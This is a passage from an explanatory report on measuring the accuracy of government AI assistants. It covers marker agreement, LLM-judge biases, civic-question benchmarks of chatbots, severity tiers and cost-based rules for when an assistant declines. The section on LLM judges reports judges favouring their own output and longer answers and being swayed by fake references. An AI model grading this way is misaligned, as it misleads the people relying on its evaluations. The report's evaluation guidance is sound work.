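Finally, the tester should ask each question more than once, because a language model's answers can vary in wording and sometimes in substance. Two assistants could both get 90% of answers right but differ in how their errors are spread. One is always wrong about the same tenth of the questions and always right about the rest. The other has a one-in-ten chance of error on every question, so if ten people ask it the same thing, the chance that all ten get a right answer is only 35%. One run through the test set can't distinguish these two assistants, but ten runs can. The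 test set still needs variety, because asking 100 questions ten times doesn't test the subjects those questions leave out.

### Marking by experts

In Canada, experts from 15 departments marked at least 30% of AI Answers' output over four trials (FWD50, *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on*, 2026). Experts disagree, and the reported error rate can depend on how the agency settles their disagreements.

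Suppose two experts mark the same 200 answers independently. Each fails ten, but they fail only six of the same ones, so they agree on 192 answers, or 96%. That sounds excellent. Yet two people who failed 5% of answers at random, without reading them, would agree 90.5% of the time, because nearly everything would get a pass from both. Cohen's kappa removes this agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

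The two experts agree on 96% of answers, and chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. Their chance-corrected agreement is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The error rate is 3% if an answer counts as wrong only when both experts fail it, and 7% if one expert's failing mark is enough. An agency with a 5% ceiling could pass or fail its own assistant by choosing between these rules after seeing the marks.

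Markers can agree much more closely when they have a reference in front of them. In *Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 study of legal question answering, two authors without specialist legal training marked answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents, and reached a kappa of 0.88. This suggests that a good reference can partly make up for a marker's lack of expertise, though someone with expertise still has to write it.

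A third person, ideally from the department responsible for the rule, should settle disputes between markers without knowing who gave which mark. The decision should also go into the rubric, so that the next pair doesn't have to argue again about, for example, whether an answer about a new claim must mention backdating. Neither the British nor the Canadian account of its trials gives a figure for agreement between markers, so it is hard to tell how reliable their accuracy scores are.

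### Language models as markers

Experts cannot read every answer, so agencies also use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, describes automated grading as increasingly central to how organisations measure AI. The judge receives a prompt with the rubric, the user's question, the reference answer and the assistant's answer, and returns a mark, often with a reason. According to the DSIT record, GOV.UK Chat's developers use judges to score factual precision, factual recall, relevance and groundedness.

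The grading prompt can be simple. RAND, an American research organisation, compared several ways of grading with language models and found that putting a single full rubric in the prompt gave the most accurate results. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria was consistently less accurate. In several cases the single-rubric method matched or beat non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

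Even a judge that classifies most answers correctly can badly misstate an assistant's error rate, because most assistants now make few errors. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale, and they classified 96.5% of answers correctly on average. A judge with that accuracy misclassifies 35 of every 1,000 answers. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, a true error rate of 5%. The measured error rate would be 1.5% if all 35 mistakes were wrong answers marked correct, and 8.5% if they were all correct answers marked wrong.

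Real judges differ this much in how lenient they are. On one group of test items, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by passing wrong answers, while GPT-5.5 erred only by failing right ones. The share of mistakes that were lenient also varied with the prompt, from 81% with a basic prompt to 52% with a long, detailed one. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges gave higher marks than a human expert did, by between 2 and 7 percentage points on average. Grok 4.3 had the smallest bias of the four because its harsh and generous marks largely cancelled out, but it had the largest typical gap from the expert's marks.

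By contrast, the judge in *Beyond Case Law* was too strict. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers, often because they were correct but short on detail, and wrongly passed 0.9%. It agreed with human markers 88.3% of the time, but this gives a kappa of about 0.74, well below the 0.88 between the two human markers. For this reason, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, criticise validating judges by raw agreement. An agency can correct for a judge's bias if experts have marked a sample of the same answers, using the method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

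Style also affects the marks. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews research in which judges favoured longer answers and their own output, and in which fake references and rich formatting could sway them. Official assistants always attach links, so a judge might give credit for a link that doesn't support the answer. If the judge compares two answers side by side, their order can also affect the verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) swapped the order and found that the smallest judge model changed 32% of its verdicts, while the stronger MiniMax models changed between 12% and 15%. The tester can run every comparison in both orders and discard the verdicts that flip.

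Using a judge model from a different company reduces self-preference. GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and its evaluation software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, supports judges from Amazon's Nova family. Majithia and colleagues used one small Llama model both as a judge and as one of the models being judged, and they warn that its score may be too high.

Different companies' models still tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. If the assistant adds both parents' salaries, a judge without a reference answer may well make the same mistake and pass the answer. A panel of judges doesn't solve this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority votes did little to improve reliability,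 because panel members made mistakes on the same items.

AI Answers also uses a scoring method that relies less on an LLM judge's knowledge. It finds earlier answers similar to the new one and reuses the experts' scores for them. This method supplied 174 of the 1,155 evaluations in the third trial. The reused score can be wrong when two answers have similar wording but different meanings, such as "you would keep half" and "you would keep three quarters". Both this method and LLM judges are good for comparing versions and flagging suspicious answers, but experts should directly score the answers used to decide whether an assistant meets its floor.

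### Severity tiers

Even perfect marking leaves a problem if the agency then adds up all the errors as though they were equal. Severity tiers group errors by the harm they can do, and each tier has its own limit. For Child Benefit, a simple scheme might look like this:

| Tier | Harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | A large loss that the person cannot easily undo | The assistant tells an eligible parent that they cannot claim, and the backdating period runs out |
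| Moderate | A cost or setback that the person can put right | The assistant tells a parent that no charge applies, and a tax bill arrives later |
| Minor | Wasted time | The link leads to a general page about benefits |

Markers should judge severity by what a reasonable person would do after reading the answer, since they rarely learn what the actual user did. The generic answer to the Child Benefit question could belong in the severe tier if it would discourage many parents from claiming. A refusal can also be severe if it leaves someone with a deadline that day without an answer or a telephone number.

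Suppose one version of an assistant makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers, two of them severe, and its replacement makes 40, ten of them severe. Accuracy has risen from 95% to 96%, but five times as many people face a loss they cannot easily undo. An average can also hide a wide spread in quality. When Majithia and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.2 without examples in the prompt, half of its answers scored about 0.96 or more, but the mean was 0.81 because a minority scored very low.

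The Canadian Digital Service reported harm separately from accuracy. Experts marked 800 answers from the first trial and found none harmful. The announcement doesn't define "harmful", and it discusses the result alongside attempts to manipulate the system, so a wrong answer about a visa deadline may not have counted. The sample was also too small to detect rare errors reliably. If one answer in 1,000 were severely wrong, 800 answers would have a 45% chance of including none, yet an assistant that gave 50,000 answers a day would mislead about 50 people a day. To find such errors, an agency needs extra test questions on the subjects where a mistake does the most harm, such as the right to stay in the country or the last date for an appeal.

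## How accurate are the general chatbots people would otherwise ask?

If an agency holds back an assistant because it makes too many mistakes, some of the people it would have served will ask a general chatbot instead. ChatGPT and its rivals already answer questions about tax, benefits and visas, as do the AI summaries above Google's search results. Their accuracy is therefore a second baseline, alongside the call centre's. An assistant that is wrong 10% of the time does harm if people would otherwise have read the official page carefully, but may do good if they would have asked a chatbot that is wrong 30% of the time.

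In the United Kingdom, 54% of adults use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, and 75% of online adults read AI search summaries at least sometimes. The Government Digital Service cited these figures, from the regulator Ofcom, when it launched GOV.UK Chat. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Google's summaries have 2.5 billion monthly users worldwide, according to a company figure in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

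None of these figures counts the people who ask about official rules, but a September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults comes closer. *Can you trust AI*, by the consumer organisation Which?, reports that just over one in ten always or often rely on AI for legal advice, and one in six for financial advice. About half of AI users trust the answers to a great or reasonable extent. In Which?'s tests, ChatGPT wrongly said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen countries. The requirement applies only to people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need.

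### Answers from memory

CitizenQuery-UK is the largest test of chatbots on questions about UK government information. Majithia and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B model write 22,066 questions and answers from GOV.UK pages, and published results for eleven models in February 2026. Seven models answered 7,355 questions each, and the other four, all versions of ChatGPT, answered a sample of 500. None of the models could search the web, so they relied on their training.

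The average score ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, with ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both around 0.81. The score combines precision and recall, so 0.87 doesn't mean that 87% of answers were right.

All the models wrote too much. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference, often in tables or loosely related asides, and even Gemini 3 Flash made about five more. When Majithia and colleagues put three short example answers in the prompt, six of the models made fewer claims, but five of those six scored lower, so prompting for brevity isn't an obvious remedy. The lower scores matter to agencies whose assistants write only a few sentences.

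The scoring may overrate long answers. Suppose a reference contains ten facts and a chatbot's answer makes 27 claims. To reach 0.92, Claude 4.5 Haiku's median, the judge would have to accept about 23 of the 27 claims as supported, with only ten facts to check them against. Some of the 23 could be restatements, but the judge, a small Llama model, was probably lenient too. The same Llama model also outscored ChatGPT 5.2 when it was tested as a chatbot, which is hard to believe.

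None of the eleven models declined more than 1.6% of the questions. It was reasonable for them to try, since GOV.UK contained an answer to every question. But some answers scored very low, and users had no refusals to help them tell these from the good ones. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* notes that users tend to follow wrong automated advice because they miss the signs of error or trust the system's judgement above their own.

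### Answers with web search

Most consumer chatbots can now search the web, so testing them without search understates what they can do. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same search tool, with up to three rounds of searching and ten pages per question. Experts chose 576 official pages from Canada, the United States and Australia, split equally between federal, state or provincial, and local government. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote multiple-choice questions from these pages, and two researchers checked every question, leaving 4,097. Each question has eight options, and a model scores only if it picks all the correct options and no others.

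| Model | Accuracy | Questions on which it searched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 68% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | At least 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 14% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 60% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57% | 69% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 55% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51% | At least 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | At least 99% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 came last here but first in CitizenQuery-UK. Answers score well on one test by containing many supported claims, while on the other a nearly complete selection scores zero. An agency that relied on either ranking could easily choose a model that suits its purposes poorly.

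The all-or-nothing marking also makes these error rates look worse than they would in conversation. GPT-5.4 was among the models that failed a question about which secondary-school children can still attract Australia's Child Care Subsidy. When the researchers gave it the official page, it correctly wrote that a child who needs supervision must be 13 or under, or between 14 and 18 with a disability. But it then selected "13–18 years and needs supervision" and scored nothing. A parent who read the whole reply would have seen both the correct rule and the wrong summary of it.

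The format doesn't explain everything, though, because people did much better with it. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on 150 of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on the same 150. The volunteers came from the researchers' personal networks, and few members of the public would be as careful. Still, a person patiently reading an official page is a better baseline than any of these chatbots.

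The ten models were also less accurate on questions about lower levels of government, averaging 66% on federal questions, 63% on state or provincial ones and 57% on local ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored more than 22 percentage points lower on local questions than on federal ones. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on local questions, perhaps because it searched on 93% of them and only 40% of federal ones. A city council can therefore expect most general chatbots to answer its residents less accurately than they answer a national tax authority's customers.

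### Where searching goes wrong

To find out why models failed, Liu and colleagues put each failed question to the model again, this time with search switched off and the right page pasted into the prompt. If the model still got it wrong, they classed the error as a failure of comprehension. If it now got it right, they looked at the log of the first attempt:

- In 34.5% of failures, the model hadn't searched at all.
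- In 37.6%, it had searched but hadn't retrieved the page.
- In most of the rest, it had retrieved the page and still answered wrongly.

The first two groups make up 72.1% of failures, and the study attributes them to retrieval. Their share ranged from 49% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 93% for Gemini 3 Flash, which seldom searched. Depending on the model, only 2.3% to 4.8% of failures persisted once the model had the page.

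The 72.1% figure probably overstates the share of real errors that better searching would fix. Each question came from a single page, and many of the wrong options were altered details from that page, so giving a model the page almost gives away the answer. A family's question about Child Benefit may need two or three pages and some arithmetic. The method also counts it as a retrieval failure when a model finds the same rule on a different official page but misapplies it.

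Even so, the result favours official assistants that always search official content, since they can't answer from memory without searching. But one search may not be enough. When Liu and colleagues ran a single web search per question and gave the models the top three results, average accuracy rose by less than a percentage point over no search. Letting the models decide when and how to search raised it by ten points. A single search should work better on an official index, which contains far less irrelevant material than the web, but an agency would need to test this.

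### Voting rules in English and Spanish

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) graded chatbots' written answers to questions about voting in ten American states. Unlike multiple-choice questions, this method shows what a chatbot writes when it isn't given options. The study comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation and extremism. It put 15 practical questions and five loaded ones per state to six models in two languages, producing 2,400 answers. The models were the free defaults in June 2026, tested with web search enabled: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark.

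Seven analysts marked the practical answers against references they had prepared from official sources. Under their standard, which resembles the British one, an answer whose core was correct still failed if a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. In English, 71% of answers passed, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. The pass rate was 89% for GPT-5.5, 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and between 61% and 66% for the other four chatbots. The baseline therefore depends heavily on the chatbot, and an agency needs to know which ones its users favour.

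Recent changes in the law caused many of the errors. Arizona now gives voters five calendar days after the election to fix a mismatched signature, instead of five business days, but every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. The team deliberately chose states with recent changes, lawsuits and controversies, so accuracy across the whole country would probably be higher. But tax and benefits rules also change every year.

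Models also did better when a question named the exact rule. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the signature check. People who don't know a rule exists can't ask about it by name, so a test made up of precise questions will overstate accuracy.

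The share of complete and accurate answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. GPT-5.5 lost only seven percentage points, but Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. Nearly two thirds of the overall decline came from incomplete answers, which were right on the main point but left out a deadline or an alternative form of identification. Only 42% of Spanish answers to "Can I vote by mail?" passed, compared with 77% in English. The Spanish answers weren't shorter, so length doesn't explain the gap. Some also mixed up polling places and county election offices because of literal translation, which is a risk for any assistant that writes in one language and translates into another. An official assistant with the same error rate in both languages would therefore be a bigger improvement over these chatbots for Spanish speakers than for English speakers.

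The models did well on the loaded questions, which assumed a false claim about election fraud or security. They rejected the claim 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. However, five of the six models failed to reject a less concrete claim about "ballot harvesting" in North Carolina. Fact-checkers had also already covered many of the false claims at length, which they haven't done for a parent's private misunderstanding of the Child Benefit charge.

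Government sites supplied 60% of the links in the practical answers, so agencies already influence what general chatbots tell people. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to remove stale pages and outdated PDFs, and to check periodically what the chatbots are telling voters. An agency can do both whether or not it launches an assistant, and the work would improve the accuracy of the general chatbots that an assistant would be compared with.

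### Answers that change from day to day

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has been asking several chatbots the same 22 questions every day to measure how much their answers vary over time. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks, or about 1,540 answers per chatbot if none were missed. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on contested subjects.

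Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive questions. The weaknesses were more like those of the American election answers. Some chatbots presented an old figure or policy as current, and several gave a rule from one nation of the United Kingdom as if it applied to all four. A pensioner in Aberdeen who asked about winter heating could easily get the rules for England. Full Fact also found clear inconsistency in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped producing a coherent answer.

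Liu and colleagues ran 410 of their questions three times, and each model's accuracy varied by only 2.2 percentage points on average. This gives some support to the ranking of models, but individual answers can still change while the average stays steady. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once per model and language, so they describe differences between models as indicative rather than exact. An agency that tests a rival chatbot should repeat its questions on several days.

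It should also record exactly what it tested. In an earlier trial, Full Fact couldn't tell which version of a chatbot people were getting in apps or online, so it sampled three Gemini models, from 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, through Google's developer interface. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the public app's instructions and safeguards. Researchers can test the app itself, as they did for States United's *AI and Elections*. They collected 402 answers in early 2026 from a free ChatGPT subscription and from Google's AI, using both a private browsing session and an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing.

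OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since CitizenQuery-UK, CIVI and the election study, so today's chatbots are probably more accurate than the published results suggest. But they may not have improved equally on every kind of error. When five of six models give the same outdated deadline, the cause may be that the old date is easier to find online, and a more capable model will not necessarily correct the error.

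### Does GOV.UK Chat do better?

In March 2026 the Government Digital Service wrote that GOV.UK Chat "scores higher than widely-used consumer AI assistants" on government-related questions. It didn't name the assistants or publish their scores or the test questions. It also didn't say when the test took place or whether the assistants could search the web. Its longer technical account in May describes how the team evaluates GOV.UK Chat but doesn't compare it with other products.

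The claim is plausible because GOV.UK Chat searches only official guidance, gives more weight to current pages and can decline to answer. Each of these should prevent errors that the general chatbots made. But the British rubric requires answers to follow GOV.UK's content standards, which consumer chatbots don't write to, so they could lose marks for correct answers that draw on other sources or contain a lot of extra material. Without seeing the rubric used for the comparison, an outsider can't tell how much of GOV.UK Chat's lead comes from better information.

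The comparison also has to count unanswered questions. GOV.UK Chat's published figures are 90% accuracy and an 88% answer rate. Out of 100 in-scope questions, that would mean about 79 accurate answers, nine inaccurate answers and 12 questions left unanswered. A chatbot that answered all 100 and got 82 right would score eight points lower on accuracy, but it would give about three more accurate answers and about twice as many inaccurate ones.

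The Government Digital Service could find out whether GOV.UK Chat is more accurate than the main general chatbots by running a blind, side-by-side test, like the one that suits comparisons with call-centre staff. It would need to use named versions of the chatbots with search on, and repeat the test as models change. GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's models, so a better model may improve both it and its competitors, and any lasting lead has to come from GOV.UK Chat's index, instructions and checks.

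### From a benchmark to one agency's assistant

A model's good score doesn't necessarily carry over to an assistant built on it. In CIVI, Mistral Large 3 answered 32% of questions correctly without search and 55% with it, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about four percentage points lower with search than without it. An official assistant adds its own index, prompt, router and safety checks, any of which could change its accuracy as much as search did in these tests.

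Benchmarks also do not weight subjects by how often the public asks about them. CitizenQuery-UK gives every page equal weight, and CIVI divides its pages equally between countries, levels of government and four policy areas. An assistant could score well on either and still fail on the few subjects that make up most of an agency's traffic. A benchmark also cannot measure how many of the agency's users would otherwise have asked a chatbot, phoned or given up, which determines how much weight this baseline deserves.

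People also leave out details when they ask questions, and the election study did not test whether chatbots notice. It used single, standardised questions with no follow-up, and CIVI supplied the possible answers. If a multiple-choice question about the Child Benefit charge offered "a quarter", "half" and "all of it", a model could choose correctly without noticing that the parent had never mentioned pension contributions.

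## How do the costs of errors determine the accuracy to require?

Error rates leave out people who get no answer. An agency therefore can't use them alone to tell whether an assistant that answers nearly everyone but is sometimes wrong serves the public better than a phone line that few people get through to. If the agency measures the harm from wrong answers and from unanswered questions on the same scale, it can compare the two services and work out how accurate the assistant has to be.

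### Adding up the losses

Suppose 100 people have a question. The expected loss from wrong answers is the number of wrong answers, times the chance that a person acts on one, times the harm if they do. The agency then adds the loss from leaving people unanswered:

loss = (wrong answers × chance of acting × harm) + (people unanswered × cost of no answer)

The following example combines invented losses with figures from two countries, so it can't show whether either country's service is good enough. One unit of loss is the trouble of getting no answer and having to look elsewhere. Suppose 40% of people who get a wrong answer act on it, and each of them loses 50 units. The average loss from a wrong answer is then 20 units. A right answer causes no loss.

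The table's figures for the assistant are GOV.UK Chat's answer rate of 88% and accuracy of 90%. Its figures for the phone line are for the Canada Revenue Agency's in 2024–25, when 32 of 100 callers reached an agent. The line's accuracy was 56% in the auditors' test calls about benefits and 92% in the agency's own reviews of recordings, so the table includes both figures.

| Service | People answered | Wrong answers | Loss from wrong answers | Loss from no answer | Total loss |
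|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, 90% accurate | 88 | 8.8 | 176 | 12 | 188 |
| Phone line, 56% accurate | 32 | 14.1 | 282 | 68 | 350 |
| Phone line, 92% accurate | 32 | 2.6 | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| No service | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The assistant does far less harm than the phone line if the auditors' figure is right, and clearly more if the agency's figure is right. Both services do more harm than having no service. When a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as no answer, an answer is worth giving only if it is right at least 95% of the time.

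Few people think Canada should disconnect its tax agency's phones. But anyone who would keep a 92% accurate line open must think that a wrong answer does less than 12.5 times as much harm as no answer. Before an agency applies its own estimates of these harms to an assistant, it can check them against its call centre. If the estimates imply that the call centre should close, the agency has probably overstated the harm of errors or understated the harm of going without an answer.

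### The break-even error rate

The break-even error rate is the one at which the assistant and the baseline lose the same amount. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the assistant's error rate gives:

break-even error rate = s × (baseline error rate) + (1 − s) × (cost of no answer ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

Here s is the baseline's answer rate divided by the assistant's, or 32 ÷ 88 = 36%. The formula applies when the assistant answers at least as many people as the baseline. For the 36% of its answers that an agent would otherwise have given, the assistant can be wrong as often as agents are. The other 64% go to people who would otherwise have received no answer, and the assistant can be wrong on at most 5% of these, because receiving no answer does a twentieth as much harm as receiving a wrong one.

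If agents are 56% accurate, as the auditors' figure has it, the break-even error rate is 0.36 × 44% + 0.64 × 5%, or about 19%, so the assistant needs to be about 81% accurate. If agents are 92% accurate, which is the agency's figure, the assistant needs to be about 94% accurate. A 90% accurate assistant would therefore be acceptable only under the auditors' figure.

The required accuracy depends much less on the invented costs than on the phone line's accuracy. Doubling the cost of a wrong answer to 40 units raises the requirement by less than two percentage points in either case, while the disagreement about the phone line's accuracy changes it by 13 points. An agency that doubts its estimates of harm can still set a reasonable minimum accuracy, but it first needs good test calls to measure how accurate the phone line is.

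Better access to the phone line can lower the accuracy required of the assistant. The Canada Revenue Agency has since raised the share of individual callers it serves to more than 80%. If 80 of 100 callers reach an agent and the phone line is 56% accurate, the assistant would need to be only about 60% accurate to match it, because agents would now mislead many more people. If the phone line is 92% accurate, the assistant would still need to be about 92% accurate.

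Without the assistant, some users would phone, while others would ask a general chatbot, read the official page or give up. The agency should calculate the loss for each group and weight it by the group's size.

### When the assistant should decline

An assistant doesn't have to answer every question with the same readiness. Suppose it has a chance p of being right about a particular question. If it answers, the expected loss is (1 − p) × the cost of an error. If it declines and refers the person elsewhere, the loss is the cost of the referral. Answering is better when:

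p > 1 − (cost of referral ÷ cost of an error)

If a refusal costs 1 and an error costs 20, the assistant should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 95%. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow's 1970 work. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for an error that costs 1 and a refusal that costs 0.2, which gives a threshold of 80%.

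*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same rule to scoring tests. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 95%, the penalty is 19 points, so a wrong answer scores 20 points less than a right one and "I don't know" scores one point less, as in the illustration. A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for errors rewards guessing.

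The cost of a refusal depends on where the person goes next. A cost of 1 assumes that they lose only some time. If they ask a general chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time, and its errors do as much harm as the assistant's, each refusal costs 4 units and the threshold falls to 80%. A quick transfer to a well-informed adviser would keep this cost low and justify a stricter threshold. The Government Digital Service is working on such transfers to departments' support staff.

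Asking for more detail is often better than answering at once or refusing. In the website pilot, GOV.UK Chat left some ambiguous questions unanswered, so the team enabled it to ask clarifying questions. Suppose it has an 85% chance of answering correctly, and asking a clarifying question would raise this to 98%, with a loss of 0.2 units to the user. Answering at once would lose 3 units on average and referring the person would lose 1, but asking first would lose only 0.6, including the 0.2 for the question.

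Chow's rule depends on the true chance that an answer is right, which nobody knows. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of such methods, warns that the rule isn't appropriate when a system's confidence is only estimated from data. The probabilities that language models assign to their own words do give some indication of which answers are likely to be wrong. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) measured how well these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. The scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

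A signal of roughly that quality could flag 70% of wrong answers, but it would also flag 20% of right ones. If the assistant in the illustration declined every flagged question, it would answer 66 people instead of 88, and its accuracy would rise from 90% to 96%. The total loss would fall from 188 units to 87, which is less than with either version of the phone line or with no service. The public would lose about 16 right answers and avoid about six wrong ones, which is worthwhile when a wrong answer counts 20 times as much as an unanswered question.

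Developers can't leave it to the model to set the confidence threshold for answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, with no instruction about when to abstain. The model tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%, which would suit a service where a wrong answer was only 1.6 times as harmful as no answer. When given a threshold, the model followed it imperfectly and gave too little weight to its own confidence.

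A safer method is to have experts mark a sample of answers, then calculate the total loss at a range of thresholds and choose the one with the lowest. This still won't catch answers drawn from an outdated official page.

### A limit for each severity tier

The illustration gives every wrong answer the same cost, but a wrong link and a missed appeal do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a severe error costs 200 units, a moderate one 20 and a minor one 2. If answering is to be no worse than staying silent, errors can cost at most 1 unit per answer on average. The agency can divide that unit between the tiers and then divide each share by the cost of an error:

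| Tier | Cost of an error | Share of the allowed loss | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 | 0.4 | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 20 | 0.4 | 2% |
| Minor | 2 | 0.2 | 10% |

An assistant could meet all three limits with an overall accuracy of only 88%, while one that is 98% accurate could fail badly. If all of the second assistant's errors were severe, they would cost 4 units per answer. Even one severe error in every 100 answers would be five times the limit.

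The agency can defensibly divide the allowed loss in more than one way. The assistant can't apply the tiers as it answers, because it can't predict which error it will make. It can identify the subject of the question, so the agency can set a stricter confidence threshold for subjects where errors tend to be severe. For a question about an appeal deadline, where any error might cost 200 units, Chow's rule gives a threshold of 99.5%.

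Refusing can also harm the person on such subjects. If the deadline is today and a refusal would cost the person 50 units, the threshold drops to 75%. The assistant should probably then give its best reading of the rule and a telephone number rather than just refuse.

### Do people act on wrong answers?

The 40% chance of acting on a wrong answer was invented, but an experiment with caseworkers suggests it is plausible. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people claim benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme, without outside sources. One group worked alone. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were right.

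Caseworkers working alone got 49% of the questions right. They got 57% right with a chatbot that was 53% to 73% accurate, 73% with one that was 80% to 93% accurate, and 76% with one that was at least 96% accurate. On average, then, even a mediocre chatbot helped people who found the questions hard.

The average obscures how accurate caseworkers were when the chatbot was wrong. On 35 of the questions, at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The first three columns of figures below show caseworkers' accuracy on those questions. The last column, calculated from those three, shows the chatbot accuracy at which the gains from right suggestions equal the losses from wrong ones.

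| Difficulty | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion misled about 45 in every 100 caseworkers who saw it, close to the invented 40%. On hard questions it misled only about nine in 100, because most caseworkers would have been wrong anyway. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the 81% is a rough estimate, but the pattern makes sense. An assistant therefore needs to be most accurate on the questions that people can usually answer for themselves, and an agency can't excuse errors on those questions by pointing to good results on difficult ones.

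The caseworkers' perception of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and this share didn't change significantly with the chatbot's quality. If trained staff can't detect a poor chatbot after 45 questions, a member of the public who asks one or two is unlikely to.

Unlike the caseworkers, members of the public can check an answer elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered about half of them correctly. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Of the 199, 82 consulted ordinary web pages on all six questions and 63 on none. Whether someone checked depended mainly on the person and hardly at all on whether the chatbot was right.

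Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Opening ordinary web pages did not measurably change accuracy. That result may not apply to questions about government rules, because the researchers chose questions on which search results mislead people, whereas a clear official page would settle many questions about tax or benefits. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm and used emojis, so an official assistant has good reason to keep a plain tone.

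### Do warnings and source links help?

If a warning made people check answers, an agency could assume that errors did less harm and accept a lower minimum accuracy. The Government Digital Service tells new users to double-check GOV.UK Chat's answers, and reports that people expect such warnings and appreciate features for checking the source. However, experiments on whether these warnings and features change what people believe or do have been mostly discouraging.

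In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots included a confidence label or a list of sources. Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average, and wrong answers at 3.63. One of the wrong answers recommended a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high.

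A high-confidence label raised an answer's perceived accuracy by 0.15 points compared with a low-confidence label, about as much as being correct did. A wrong label could therefore cancel out the small difference people perceive between right and wrong answers. No type of label or source display differed significantly from the others, or from no display, in its effect on perceived accuracy. People also interpreted the labels differently in interviews. Some took "85% confidence" as the chance that the answer was right, and one person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. Participants in the main experiment couldn't open the sources and had nothing at stake, so real users may be more careful.

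*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. More detailed labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but no label made them less susceptible to its advice. The study used personal advice, where feelings matter more than in tax questions, but an agency that relies on a warning still needs evidence that its own warning works better.

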